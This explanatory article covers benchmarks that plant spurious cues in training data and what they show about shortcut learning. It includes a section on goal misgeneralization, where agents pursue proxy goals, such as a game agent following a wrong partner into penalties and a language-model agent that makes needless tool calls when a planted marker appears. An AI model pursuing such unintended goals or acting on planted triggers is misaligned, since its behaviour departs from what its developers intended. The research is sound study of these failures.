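# Synthetic benchmarks with adjustable spurious cues, and what they show about misgeneralization

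## Why researchers plant misleading cues in training data

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Its designers collect cases, label each with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match. Training scores only the answers, so if two properties of the cases both predict the right answer, a model can pass by using either one, even though its designers may have had only one in mind. Researchers study this situation with synthetic benchmarks that have adjustable cues. They add an irrelevant property to the training cases, choose how often it agrees with the right answer, and test which property the trained model uses.

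The standard example uses MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) coloured each image red or green so that the colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in testing. In a simplified version, the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), and in training most low digits are red and most high digits are green. The digit's shape is the *core feature*, the property the designer wants the model to use. The colour is a *spurious cue*, which predicts the right answer in training but has no lasting connection with it. A model that sorts by colour has learned a *shortcut*, a rule that relies on a spurious cue.

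Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, gives the example of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background is a spurious cue for classifying birds but the core feature for classifying habitats. The survey also separates cues that exist in the world (waterbirds live near water) from cues that come from data collection, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. The colour in coloured-digit datasets is a cue of the second kind, but the experimenter adds it deliberately.

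### Two rules with the same score

Suppose 10 of 100 training images are mislabelled, so that the shape points to the labelled answer in the other 90. The colour also points to the labelled answer in 90 images, and its exceptions are independent of the labelling errors. Shape and colour then have the same *agreement rate*, the share of training images in which a feature points to the labelled answer. This gives four kinds of image, because the labelled answer can match both features, only the shape, only the colour, or neither.

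| Shape | Colour | Images per 100, in training and in a matched test | Images per 100 after red and green change places | Sorting by shape | Sorting by colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 81 | 9 | Correct | Correct |
| Right | Wrong | 9 | 81 | Correct | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 9 | 1 | Wrong | Correct |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 9 | Wrong | Wrong |

Sorting by shape gets 90 of the 100 training images right, made up of 81 that sorting by colour also gets right and 9 that it gets wrong. Sorting by colour gets 90 right too. Both rules also score 90 on a test set of new images with the same colour pattern and the same rate of labelling errors. Combining the two features can't beat 90, because each is right half the time when they disagree. If red and green are swapped in the test set, sorting by shape still scores 90, but sorting by colour scores 10.

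The two rules give opposite answers on images where shape and colour indicate different labels. These *conflict cases* make up 18% of the training data, a share called the *conflict rate*. After the swap, they make up 82% of the images. If shape and colour always matched the label, the conflict rate would be zero and no training image would distinguish the two rules.

Real networks do learn to rely on spurious cues. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) rendered the strokes of handwritten digits with a texture specific to each class. When texture and digit matched in every training image, a small convolutional network scored 98.2% on new images that kept the match and 3.2% on images where texture and digit conflicted. On the conflicting images, it chose the class that matched the texture 90.1% of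 the time. This last figure measures *cue reliance*, the extent to which a model's decisions follow the spurious cue on a specified test. It also rules out mere confusion from the odd-looking images, which would have scattered the wrong answers over the other classes.

Ordinary testing misses all this because the test set is matched to the training data. Developers shuffle their cases and set aside a portion for testing, typically a fifth. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, points out that the shortcut is then equally present in both portions. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the makers of MNIST shuffled it so that training and test images would come from similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test a fair sample of the training conditions, but it removes the information about which properties stay stable from one writer to the next.

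Models can score almost the same on test data that resembles their training data, yet have learned very different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same examples of a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. On test data resembling the training examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first (if the doctor visited the lawyer, it does not follow that the lawyer visited the doctor), scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

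The problem is older than neural networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects scattered failures of this kind and compares them with cases from animal psychology. In one, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they seemed to be using fine differences of colour, which their eyes should barely register. (The paper relies on a colleague's recollection for this story, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.) In a toy experiment similar to the one with coloured digits, a simple network learned to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no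 longer predicted the answer.

Geirhos and colleagues arrange the rules a model could learn in nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, fewer also work on test data from the same distribution, and fewer still keep working when conditions change. If a model's rule fits the training data but fails on the matching test data, the model has overfit, for example by memorising its examples. Shortcuts work on the matching test data and fail only when conditions change, which is why they went unnoticed for so long.

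### Distribution shift and inductive bias

The exchange of red and green is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases seen in training and those met later. Shifts outside benchmarks are less clear-cut. A network that learned to recognise cows from photographs of pastures may fail on a cow standing on a beach. The shift exposes a shortcut the model was already using, and a model can rely on one for years if conditions don't change.

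When several rules fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one a model learns. *Inductive bias* is the tendency of a model and its training method to arrive at some of these rules sooner than others. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the architecture, the loss function (the formula that scores errors in training), the optimiser that adjusts the model, and the training data. Experiments with planted cues treat the data separately because the experimenter sets them. In the stars-and-moons task, the architecture alone could have changed the outcome, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, would have had no access to the location rule. Park and colleagues saw a milder effect of the same sort. With texture and digit in perfect agreement, a small attention-based network still got 48.0% of the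 conflict cases right, compared with 3.2% for the convolutional network.

A model can also learn a shortcut when there is no tie. If colour agreed with the label in 95 of the 100 images and shape in 90, sorting by colour would be the more accurate rule on the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues set up their digits this way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this situation from a tie. Its example of a cue that predicts better is the surgical ink that doctors draw around skin lesions they judge cancerous. The ink may reflect knowledge that is not in the rest of the picture, so the most accurate model on such data has to use it. When several rules tie, arbitrary choices such as the random seed can decide which one the model learns. The distinction matters for remedies because more ordinary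 training can't stop a model from using a cue that lowers its training error, whereas in a tie the model could learn a good rule without losing accuracy, and the difficulty is getting it to do so.

Geirhos and colleagues go further and assert that deep networks always learn the easiest solution. Testing this claim requires a separate measure of ease, because otherwise "easiest" can come to mean whatever the network learned. The term *availability* describes how easily a model can extract a feature from the input, regardless of the feature's agreement rate. For example, a solid red color and a faint red tint can agree with a digit's label equally often but differ a lot in availability.

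### Why natural data make a poor experiment

Shortcuts turn up in plenty of data that nobody tampered with. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents tools for detecting them in medical images, lists cases in which chest drains served as a sign of a collapsed lung (patients get the drain after the diagnosis) and scanner identity predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly. Such cases show that the problem is real but are much less useful for finding out what causes it.

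A study of pneumonia detection shows how hard it is to isolate a misleading cue in real data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems and tested it on a third. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training systems and 0.815 on those from the third. A likely explanation was that the network had relied on which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one training hospital and 1.2% of those from the other, and ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could also identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more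 than 99.9% of the time. But the hospitals also differed in the age of their patients and possibly in other ways, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not fully assess these other factors.

The researchers then assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and chose the pneumonia rate for each half. With equal rates, the model performed about as well at the third hospital as at the first two. With a roughly tenfold difference in rates, its score rose at the two training hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to the third. Controlling the agreement rate gave the researchers far better evidence than the original gap.

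Some datasets contain misleading cues that researchers cannot cleanly remove. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection of real and fake news articles on which classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. All the real articles came from one news agency, whose name appeared in 99.2% of them. Verma removed the agency's name, a topic field that was enough on its own to reveal the label, and thousands of duplicates, but the score fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. It was still 0.926 after Verma also deleted the 1,000 most predictive words. The remaining cue was house style, which runs through every sentence and cannot be removed without changing the rest of the article. The same classifiers did little better than chance at ranking an independent set of true and false claims.

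In that case, the auditor knew roughly what to look for. *Mask of Truth* tested networks on medical images with various regions blanked out. It gives glaucoma detection as an example where analyzing scores can fail to reveal shortcut learning. So researchers working with natural data may not know the cue, don't know its agreement rate, and usually can't change either without changing something else.

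A planted cue removes these obstacles. The experimenter knows what it is and can set its agreement rate to 60% or 99%, make it vivid or faint, and leave the rest of the image unchanged. This control is why coloured digits remain in use. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) also tests on photographs, but it uses the digits to directly vary how often colour and label disagree. The drawback is that planted cues are less realistic. A red tint is much simpler than house style, and Park and colleagues, who also overlaid textures on photographs of objects, say they make no claim from their benchmark about the shortcuts that occur naturally in such photographs.

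### From wrong answers to wrong goals

The models so far have mostly been classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions in an environment, and training strengthens the choices that led to reward. A language model predicts how a text continues, and further training can turn it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks.

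Because agents and assistants act, a shortcut they have learned can look like a purpose. *Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations, after training with correct feedback. The best-known case, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), is a video-game agent that runs past the coin it was supposed to collect. An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is more useful for distinguishing this failure from a plain breakdown, because the same agent shows both. The agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, while an expert partner visited them in that order too. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing sensible. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong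 order, the agent skilfully followed the partner past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, even though its inputs included the penalties. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization. It also scored lower, since an agent that stood still would have scored about zero.

This example has the same structure as the digits example. In training, the agent earned the same reward for following its partner as for visiting the spheres in order. This is a *confounded reward*, one that is correct on every training case but that an agent can also earn by following a spurious cue. Following the partner is a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) bases its formal account of the problem on proxy goals. The difference between pursuing the wrong goal and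 breaking down also matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that measures which normally improve performance in new situations may do nothing for an agent with the wrong goal, or may make it better at pursuing that goal.

It is less clear whether a classifier can have a wrong goal in this sense. Langosco and colleagues see the resemblance between the two problems but think that capability and goal are hard to distinguish in a classifier. In reinforcement learning, capability corresponds roughly to a grasp of how the environment works, and goal to a grasp of what earns reward. Shah and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that the model's behaviour fit some other goal and that the model be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further training would bring the ability out. The model need not represent a goal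 internally, so a digit classifier that sorts by colour might well qualify.

Planted cues have also been tested in language models that act as agents, which are closer to the systems people use. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) planted a marker in factual questions, for which a web search was useful, and trained an agent with reinforcement learning. The agent then made many more needless searches on mathematics problems that carried the marker. In the reverse experiment, a marker planted in mathematics problems that called for running code had almost no effect on one set of factual questions and a small effect on another. A language model can evidently learn to rely on a planted cue, but it doesn't always do so. It remains unclear when models take the shortcut, and whether the answer, which comes mostly from small models and planted cues, also holds for the goals of large models.

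## Setting how often the cue agrees with the label

An experimenter who plants a cue must decide how often it will agree with the label, and this choice limits what a later failure can prove. Colored MNIST, a dataset of red and green digits from Arjovsky and colleagues, shows why.

### The construction of Colored MNIST

Each image goes through four steps:

1. Give it a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if the digit is 5 to 9.
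2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which both training and testing use.
3. Copy the final label to get a colour code, then flip the code with a probability that depends on the dataset: 0.2 in the first training set, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test set.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The colour therefore agrees with the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of the other and 10% of the test set. The shape agrees with the label in 75% of all three, because the flips in step 2 are equally common everywhere. Having two training sets gives a training method some evidence that the colour's agreement with the label is unstable. Invariant risk minimization, the remedy the paper introduces, uses the difference between them, while ordinary training pools the images from both.

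With ordinary training, a small network scored 87.4% on the training images and 17.1% on the test images, where guessing would have scored 50%. The same kind of network trained on greyscale copies scored 73.5% on the training images and 73.0% on the test images, close to the 75% that perfect digit recognition would score.

### Why the best possible classifier fails

The flips in step 3 are independent of those in step 2, so we can multiply probabilities to get the share of images in each of the four combinations of right and wrong. With the two training sets pooled in equal parts, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%. Both are right in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the images, and both are wrong in 3.75%. Only shape is right in 11.25%, and only colour in 21.25%.

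When colour and shape indicate the same label, the best prediction is that label. When they disagree, colour is right almost twice as often as shape, so the most accurate rule is to always follow colour. This rule scores 85%, from the 63.75% of images where both features are right and the 21.25% where only colour is. No other way of combining the two features does better on new images of the same sort. On the test set, following colour scores 10%.

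| Dataset | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Conflict rate | Colour right in conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training set | 75% | 80% | 35% | 57% |
| Second training set | 75% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Both, pooled | 75% | 85% | 32.5% | 65% |
| Test set | 75% | 10% | 70% | 4% |

The trained network came close to this policy. It scored 87.4% on the training images, slightly above the 85% ceiling, presumably because it memorised some of them. It scored 17.1% on the test set, slightly above 10%, which means it sometimes followed the shape. If it gave the agreed answer whenever shape and colour agreed, it must have followed the colour in about 89% of the cases where the two conflicted.

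So the failure shows that the dataset is misleading, not that the network is biased towards colour. A learner with no preference between colours and shapes, or even a mild preference for shapes, would learn the same rule if it minimised its training error well enough. Arjovsky and colleagues expected this of any method that only minimises training error.

A benchmark can expose a network's preference for the cue only if the core feature is at least as accurate as the cue. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) used a dataset, also called Colored MNIST, with ten digits, ten colours and no added label noise, so shape is always right. Colour matches the digit in 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5% of the training images. Shape is more accurate at every setting, yet networks with ordinary training classified only 75.2%, 58.1%, 44.8% and 28.2% of the conflict cases correctly, respectively.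 When digit and colour were unrelated in training, the network scored 96.4% on a test set with every combination of the two, so it could read the digits. Here the shortfall does reflect an inductive bias, although at 99.5% agreement shape is only half a percentage point more accurate than colour.

### How label noise separates agreement from conflict

In the dataset of Nam and colleagues, the conflict rate is one minus the agreement rate, so 95% agreement leaves 5% conflict cases. This relation does not hold when labels are noisy. If shape matches the label with probability *s* and colour with probability *c*, and their errors are independent, the conflict rate is *s*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *s*). With perfect labels, *s* is 1 and this reduces to 1 − *c*. With the values from Colored MNIST, the conflict rate is 32.5%, more than twice the 15% of images in which the colour does not match the label.

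The conflict rate alone can overstate how much evidence the network had against the colour. The two features conflicted in a third of its training images, but in 65% of those images the label matched the colour. In an extreme case, colour could match every label while a quarter of the labels were noise. The conflict rate would then be 25%, and the label would match the colour in every conflict case. The conflict cases that help a model learn the core feature are those in which the label matches that feature.

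The order of the steps also matters. Colored MNIST misleads an ideal learner only because the colour is derived from the label after noise has been added. If the experimenter kept the noise levels of the pooled training data but derived the colour from the preliminary label, flipping it 15% of the time, colour would agree with the final label in only 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 67.5% of the images, and shape in 75%. The best possible classifier would then sort by shape, and its accuracy would stay at 75% after any change in the colours.

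*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies the design to text classification and groups planted cues by how they become associated with the label. Some cues are generated from the label, as in Colored MNIST, and according to the paper, these can predict the label better than the genuine content of the text. Others become associated with the label through the selection of training examples. As in Colored MNIST, there are two training sets with different cue strengths and a test set that reverses the association.

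The cue's rate of agreement with the label is easy to confuse with its rate of agreement with the digit. *Fishr* (2021), a paper on another training method, says that green digits in one of the Colored MNIST training sets have a 90% chance of being in 5–9 (it swaps the two colours, which makes no difference here). That figure is correct for the label, but the chance that the digit itself is 5 or higher is about 70%, because a quarter of the labels are flipped.

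### Total or partial agreement

An experimenter can also make the cue agree with the label in every training image. If the labels are accurate, the rule based on the cue and the intended rule then fit the training data equally well, so this setting is the cleanest test of which rule a network tends to learn. An agent trained on a confounded reward is in a similar position.

When the cue always agrees with the label, the labels can't help anyone correct the model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) deliberately uses pictures of birds in which the background always matches the class. It also records the true background of every picture separately, and its methods use this record to steer the network away from the background.

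When the cue agrees with the label in only part of the training data, the remaining examples provide evidence against relying on it. The experimenter can measure how much of this evidence a model needs before it stops relying on the cue, and can test remedies that give the conflicting examples more weight. Partial agreement is probably also closer to ordinary data, where few associations hold without exception. But failures are harder to interpret, because a network with enough capacity can follow the cue and memorise the exceptions.

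### Waterbirds: pasted backgrounds

The bird pictures come from Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built from two existing collections for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). One collection has photographs of birds, each with a pixel-accurate outline of the bird. The researchers labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all others as landbirds, then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph from the other collection. Water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and land backgrounds show bamboo forests or broadleaf forests. In training, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background.

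*ExMap* (2024) lists the sizes of the four groups among the 4,795 training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

There are 240 conflict cases, 5% of the total. Because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, a land background matches the label 98.4% of the time (3,498 of 3,554 images), but a water background matches it only 85.2% of the time (1,057 of 1,241). The data therefore contain much less evidence against the rule "land means landbird" than against the rule "water means waterbird", even though the designers applied the same 95% to both classes.

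In the validation and test sets, by contrast, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues did this because the dataset is small, and a test set with the training proportions would contain too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. They could do it only because they pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves. They note that someone with an ordinary dataset would normally have no balanced set for tuning a model.

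For datasets of this kind, researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image network in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in the training data, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but what it learned from those 56 did not carry over well to new images of waterbirds on land.

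Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, explain this by how much memorising each rule requires. A model that follows the background has to memorise only the exceptions, so it has less to memorise when there are fewer of them. To test the idea, they simulated 3,000 training cases with artificial core and spurious features and varied the share of cases in which the cue matched the label. Raising that share worsened worst-group results for both small and large models. When the cue matched the label in half the cases, and so carried no information, the large models did better on the worst group than any small model.

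With pasting, the experimenter knows exactly which pixels belong to the bird and could put the same bird on either background. But the supply of outlined birds limits the size of the dataset, and a cut-out bird on a forest photograph can look odd in ways unrelated to the question being studied.

### Spawrious: generated images and shared cues

A text-to-image model can supply as many pictures as the experimenter wants. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used one, Stable Diffusion, to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings: beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow. They filled in a template with a breed, a location, a time of day, a pose and a fur colour, and generated a picture from each description. The generator sometimes left out the dog, so the researchers ran a captioning model on every picture and kept those whose captions contained the necessary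 words. This filter would not catch subtler side effects, such as if the generator tended to draw dogs smaller in one setting than in another.

Every breed has the same number of pictures. Lynch and colleagues criticised Waterbirds for its unbalanced classes, citing earlier work in which simply balancing the two classes removed most of the benchmark's difficulty. They also consider coloured digits too simple to represent the backgrounds of real photographs.

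Half of the benchmark gives each class its own cue. In the hardest version of this "one-to-one" design, most bulldogs appear in the jungle, dachshunds in the mountains, labradors in the snow and corgis in the desert. Each breed appears against its usual background in 97% of its pictures in one training set and 87% in the other, and the rest show a beach. In the test set, the bulldogs are in the mountains, the dachshunds in the snow, the labradors in the desert and the corgis in the jungle.

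The beach pictures are unusual exceptions because beaches are equally common for all four breeds, so a beach doesn't indicate any particular breed. The training data therefore contain no conflict cases, even though agreement is well below 100%. A network has to learn something about the dogs to classify them on beaches, but predicting the breed from a jungle, mountain, snow or desert background never causes a training error. In Waterbirds, the exceptions contradict the cue, so a model that relied only on the background would get all of them wrong.

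The other half of the benchmark shares cues among classes. In one version of this "many-to-many" design, bulldogs and dachshunds appear in deserts and mountains, and labradors and corgis appear on dirt and in jungles. When the two training sets are pooled, a desert image is as likely to show a bulldog as a dachshund. A network can therefore use the background to rule out two breeds with complete reliability, but it must use the dog itself to tell the other two apart. In the test set, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues argue that such patterns are common outside benchmarks, and give the example of groups of animal species that share a region in summer and migrate in winter.

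After ordinary training, ResNet50, a standard image network, scored 71% to 77% on the three one-to-one test sets and 83.8%, 53.1% and 58.7% on the many-to-many sets. All methods scored 98% to 99% on new images with the training backgrounds. In the hardest one-to-one version, a network that used only the background would have got every test image wrong, so ResNet50's score of 71.3% there suggests that it relied partly on the background.

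The versions that produced the 83.8% and 53.1% figures have the same structure and the same agreement rates, and differ only in which breeds go with which backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues found most of their pairings by random search, graded them by how badly an ordinary network did, and offer no theory of why some are harder. How far a model relies on a cue must therefore depend on how easily it can extract each feature, as well as on the agreement rate.

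### How reliance changes with the agreement rate

To trace the effect of agreement, Park and colleagues varied it in their textured digits and kept everything else fixed. They trained a simple classifier on each of ten fixed ways of turning an image into numbers, from raw pixels to the internal representations of large pretrained networks. When the texture did not match the digit, it matched some other digit, so every exception was a conflict case. The table gives their averages. It also gives the information the texture carries about the digit, in bits, from the paper's formula: log₂ 10 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/9), where *p* is the agreement rate.

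| Agreement rate | Information in the texture | Accuracy on matched test | Accuracy on conflict cases | Conflict cases classified by texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 bits | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 0.13 bits | 76.6% | 56.8% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 86.1% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 75% | 1.72 bits | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 100% | 3.32 bits | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% |

With ten classes, a texture chosen at random matches the digit 10% of the time, so the first row is the setting with no association. (With two classes, chance agreement would be 50%, so the same agreement rate means different things in different benchmarks.) Even in the first row, accuracy on conflict cases is only 58.9%, because some of the ten representations are poor. With each increase in the agreement rate, the matched test score rises while accuracy on conflict cases falls.

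Most of the damage occurs between 75% and 100% agreement. Part of the reason is that this step adds 1.6 bits of information, nearly as much as the step from 10% to 75%. It also removes the last conflict cases. Park and colleagues have no measurements inside this range, but Nam and colleagues' results for 95% to 99.5% suggest that performance falls steeply near the top of the range rather than suddenly at 100%. In their experiment, each reduction in the number of exceptions lowered accuracy on conflict cases by 13 to 17 percentage points.

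At 99.5% agreement, about 300 of MNIST's 60,000 training images are exceptions, and at 95% about 3,000 are. Neither this experiment nor the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues shows whether the share of exceptions or their number matters more, because the training set stayed the same size and the two changed together. If memorising is the main mechanism, the number should matter a good deal.

Accuracy on conflict cases at a given level of agreement differs from task to task. Nam and colleagues repeated their experiment with small photographs of objects, where the cue was a type of image corruption such as blur or noise. At 95% agreement, networks got 39.4% of the conflict cases right, compared with 75.2% for the digits. Objects are harder to recognise than digits, so the core feature competed less strongly with the cue. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature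 Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, also found that reliance on the cue depended on how strongly it was associated with the label. Their datasets included digits with stroke thickness as the cue, and chest X-rays in which the patient's sex was associated with fluid around the lungs.

Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on photographs with a texture laid over them. These networks relied on the texture at much lower levels of agreement. At 75% agreement, they classified 74.7% of the conflict cases by texture, compared with 29.3% for simple classifiers on fixed representations of the same kind of image. One likely reason is that the networks were still bad at recognising the objects. Even when the texture carried no information, they got only 30.5% of the conflict cases right.

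Training at a low agreement rate early on did not stop networks from later relying on the texture. Networks trained at 10% agreement chose the texture in 6.8% of conflict cases. After one further pass through data in which the texture was highly predictive, they chose it in 82.7%. After 48 passes, the rate was 100% regardless of the starting point. An average agreement rate over all of training would not show this change, because the most recent data had largely overwritten the effect of the earlier data.

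### A handful of marked examples

Every digit in Colored MNIST has a colour and every bird has a background. Other cues are absent from most images, so the experimenter can set both how often the cue appears and how often it agrees with the label when it does. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varies only how often the cue appears. It uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and adds a coloured square to the corner of a chosen share of the dog pictures and no others. As that share grew, a small network got worse at recognising ships with the square and dogs without it. The network had learned to treat the square as a sign of a dog and its absence as a sign of something else.

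Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, asked how rare a spurious cue can be before a network fails to learn it. They used CIFAR-10 and two greyscale datasets (MNIST and a similar one of clothing), each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images. In each dataset, they chose one class as the target and added a fixed pattern to some of its images. They marked 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 or more images, up to 5,000 in the greyscale datasets and 1,000 in CIFAR-10. The pattern was either a small shape or random noise, faint or strong, across the whole image.

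They measured the association with a *spurious score*, the share of test images for which adding the pattern raised the network's probability for the target class by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, the score was significantly higher with three marked training images than with none in all six reported combinations of dataset and target class. In some cases, one marked image among 60,000 was enough. The association also formed in CIFAR-10, where the training procedure randomly shifted the images and the pattern with them.

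It took more examples to lower accuracy. On ordinary test images accuracy hardly changed, staying between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST across all the trained networks. On test images from other classes that carried the pattern, it began to fall noticeably when the training set included around 10 to 100 marked images. The strongest noise pattern made images harder to recognize, which lowered accuracy even in networks trained without it, so only the additional fall in networks trained with it is due to the association.

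Two differences may explain why three images created an association in Yang and colleagues' experiment, while 300 exceptions failed to remove one in the experiment by Nam and colleagues. The measurements are not directly comparable, since a probability can rise by 0.1 without changing the answer. The evidence against the cue also differed. The pattern in Yang and colleagues' data never appeared on an image of another class, so training never penalised the network for using it, and it helped somewhat with the marked images. In Nam and colleagues' data, the 300 exceptions were outnumbered by 59,700 images that fitted the colour rule.

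Yang and colleagues also analysed a simplified linear model. If the pattern is strong compared with the background variation, its effect in this model rises steeply as soon as the share of marked examples exceeds zero. Real networks behaved in roughly the same way. Having a few marked images is therefore very different from having none, although both shares would round to 0% in a description of the dataset.

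The effect extends beyond artificial patterns. In another test, the researchers used photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as autumn, grass and water. They removed every training image with a given context, then put back a few from a single class, so that autumn, for instance, appeared only with aeroplanes. Ten such images significantly increased the number of other objects that the network mistook for that class in five of nine trials, and made no significant difference in the other four.

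## Setting how easy the cue is to extract

Two training sets with the same agreement rate can produce networks that behave very differently. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, demonstrated this with SpuCoMNIST, another dataset of MNIST digits. They grouped the digits into five classes of two neighbouring digits each and gave each class its own background colour, which appeared in 99.5% of the class's training images. They then varied the coloured patch in two ways. In one series they changed its size. In the other they kept the number of coloured pixels fixed and let them fall in a narrower or wider range of positions. A small convolutional network with ordinary training gave these results:

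| Coloured patch | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Medium | 66.0% | 89.9% |
| Small | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Low variation in position | 44.6% | 99.8% |
| Medium variation in position | 44.3% | 99.8% |
| High variation in position | 86.4% | 95.1% |

The agreement rate is the same in every row, but worst-group accuracy ranges from 0% to 97%. The low and medium levels of variation gave the same result.

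*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) later compared a cue that networks learn quickly with one they learn more slowly, using more natural images. Worst-group accuracy was 21.9% with the fast cue and 29.3% with the slow one. The gap is much smaller than in the digits, probably because networks learned even the slow cue before the core feature.

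A network has to construct each feature from an image's pixels, and some features are harder to construct than others. This difficulty wouldn't matter to an ideal statistician, who could read every feature directly off the image and would weigh the features only by what they reveal about the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "availability" for how easy a feature is to extract, and devised a way to make datasets in which availability and agreement rate can be set separately.

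### Two hidden features with separate settings

Each case starts with a label *y*, which is −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers, *z*<sub>c</sub> for the core feature and *z*<sub>s</sub> for the spurious cue. Both come from Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with variance 1. The curve for each feature is centred on +μ when the label is +1 and on −μ when it is −1, and each feature has its own μ. The best guess at the label from one of these numbers alone is its sign, so the feature's agreement rate ρ is the probability that its sign matches the label. That probability depends only on μ:

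μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1)

erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve. For an agreement rate of 0.9, the term in brackets is 0.8 and its inverse error function is about 0.906, so μ is about 1.28. A bell curve centred at 1.28 has a tenth of its area below zero, so 10% of the signs are wrong. For an agreement rate of 0.85, μ is about 1.04. The two numbers also have a covariance of 0.6 within each class, so they tend to be wrong on the same cases.

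The procedure then turns the two hidden numbers into an input of 100 numbers. It multiplies each hidden number by an *amplification* factor α and by a random direction *w* of length 1 in 100-dimensional space, and adds the results:

*x* = α<sub>s</sub>*z*<sub>s</sub>*w*<sub>s</sub> + α<sub>c</sub>*z*<sub>c</sub>*w*<sub>c</sub>

Amplification adds no information, because anyone who knew the directions could divide out the factors. It represents how a feature can be prominent through magnitude, as with a vivid colour, or through redundancy, as with a texture that repeats across many pixels.

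The other setting is *nesting*. Before the addition, the procedure can pass a feature's contribution through a random network of η layers. Each layer mixes the numbers and compresses them with the S-shaped tanh function. The contribution is added unchanged when η is zero, and as η increases, a model has to undo a more complicated transformation to recover the feature.

### Reliance beyond what the statistics justify

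The cue in these data carries some information about the label, so using it is not necessarily a mistake. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each trained model with the optimal classifier, which they obtain by linear discriminant analysis, a method that is exact for Gaussian data of this kind.

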